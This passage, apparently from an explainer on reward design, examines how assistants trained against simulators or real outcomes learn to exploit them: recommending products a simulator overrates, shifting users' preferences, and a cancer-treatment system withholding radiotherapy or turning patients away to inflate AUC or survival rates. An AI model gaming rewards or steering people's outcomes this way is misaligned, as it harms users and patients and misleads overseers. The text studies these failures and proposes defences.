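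But an inaccurate simulator can still train the assistant to give bad advice. Suppose one laptop is worth 0.8 to a user and another is worth 0.5, but the simulator overestimates the second laptop's battery life and values it at 0.9. The assistant gets a better rating by recommending the second laptop, even if everything it says is true. The simulator's error doesn't depend on the assistant's claims, but the assistant's recommendation determines which product the simulator evaluates. The assistant will therefore tend to learn to recommend products that the simulator overrates.

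The shopping task made such errors unlikely because the researchers had a table of every product's features. No such table exists for career advice or medical decisions, where the consequences depend on many later events. Liang and colleagues accept that long, complex chains of events will need more elaborate simulations.

Hindsight can also leave out what would have happened after a different choice. In the human study, people who didn't buy anything learned nothing further, so an assistant that talked users out of good purchases would be harder to catch than one that sold them bad products.

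Hindsight also doesn't help if the advice changes what a person wants. If an assistant persuades a job-seeker to value free time, they might still be pleased with an undemanding job a year later. Showing an evaluator the true consequences corrects false beliefs about them, but the evaluator still judges them by the new preferences.

### Rewarding real outcomes

Developers could avoid a simulator's errors by waiting to see what happens to real users, but this takes longer and exposes people to bad advice during training. It also restores the model's incentive to steer outcomes, which many of the methods in earlier sections try to remove.

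Sometimes people want a system to have that incentive. Suppose the cancer centre uses reinforcement learning to train a system that chooses who gets radiotherapy. If the reward is the AUC of the survival forecasts, the system does better by withholding treatment from patients with fast-growing tumours, because the AUC is then 0.75 instead of 0.66. A reward for survival also encourages the system to influence who lives, but the system then does better by treating these patients and keeping them alive.

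Kehrenberg and colleagues make a similar point about school districts that predict which pupils will graduate. A district wants its help to raise the chances of pupils with low forecasts, so an accuracy score would count some of its successes as errors.

Even a good outcome measure can be a bad reward if the system can improve it without helping anyone. The cancer centre could raise its survival rate from 65% to 80% by turning away every patient with a fast-growing tumour. To prevent this, the centre would have to include every referred patient in the rate. It should also reward the difference in survival between these patients and a randomly chosen comparison group, so that the system gets no credit for a new drug or a healthier set of patients.

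Rewarding outcomes is therefore most defensible when people agree on what a good outcome is, the system can't tamper with the record of it, and there are few unacceptable ways to achieve it. Six-month survival meets the first two conditions fairly well, but a centre that rewarded only survival would ignore the side effects that led it to restrict treatment. Time spent on a video platform fails the first condition. Hardt and colleagues note that a platform could increase it by recommending addictive content. When the later outcome is a poor reward, it may be safer to reward an overseer's approval, as in MONA.

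Developers can also use measured effects without rewarding a model for causing them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that give conditional forecasts, here with and without treatment. Such a model would forecast 50% survival with radiotherapy and 30% without it for fast-growing tumours, and 80% either way for slow-growing ones. The centre would then see that it could stop treating patients with slow-growing tumours, which would spare them the side effects and leave overall survival at 65%.

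The centre couldn't learn these forecasts from its old records, because it had treated everyone. It would need a randomised trial of the treatment, or records from other hospitals covering everything that had influenced both treatment decisions and survival. If a trial had assigned treatments with known probabilities, developers could also use inverse-probability weighting to estimate how a different policy would have performed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues would still test the new policy in a cluster trial, since doctors may not respond to the forecasts as the developers expect.
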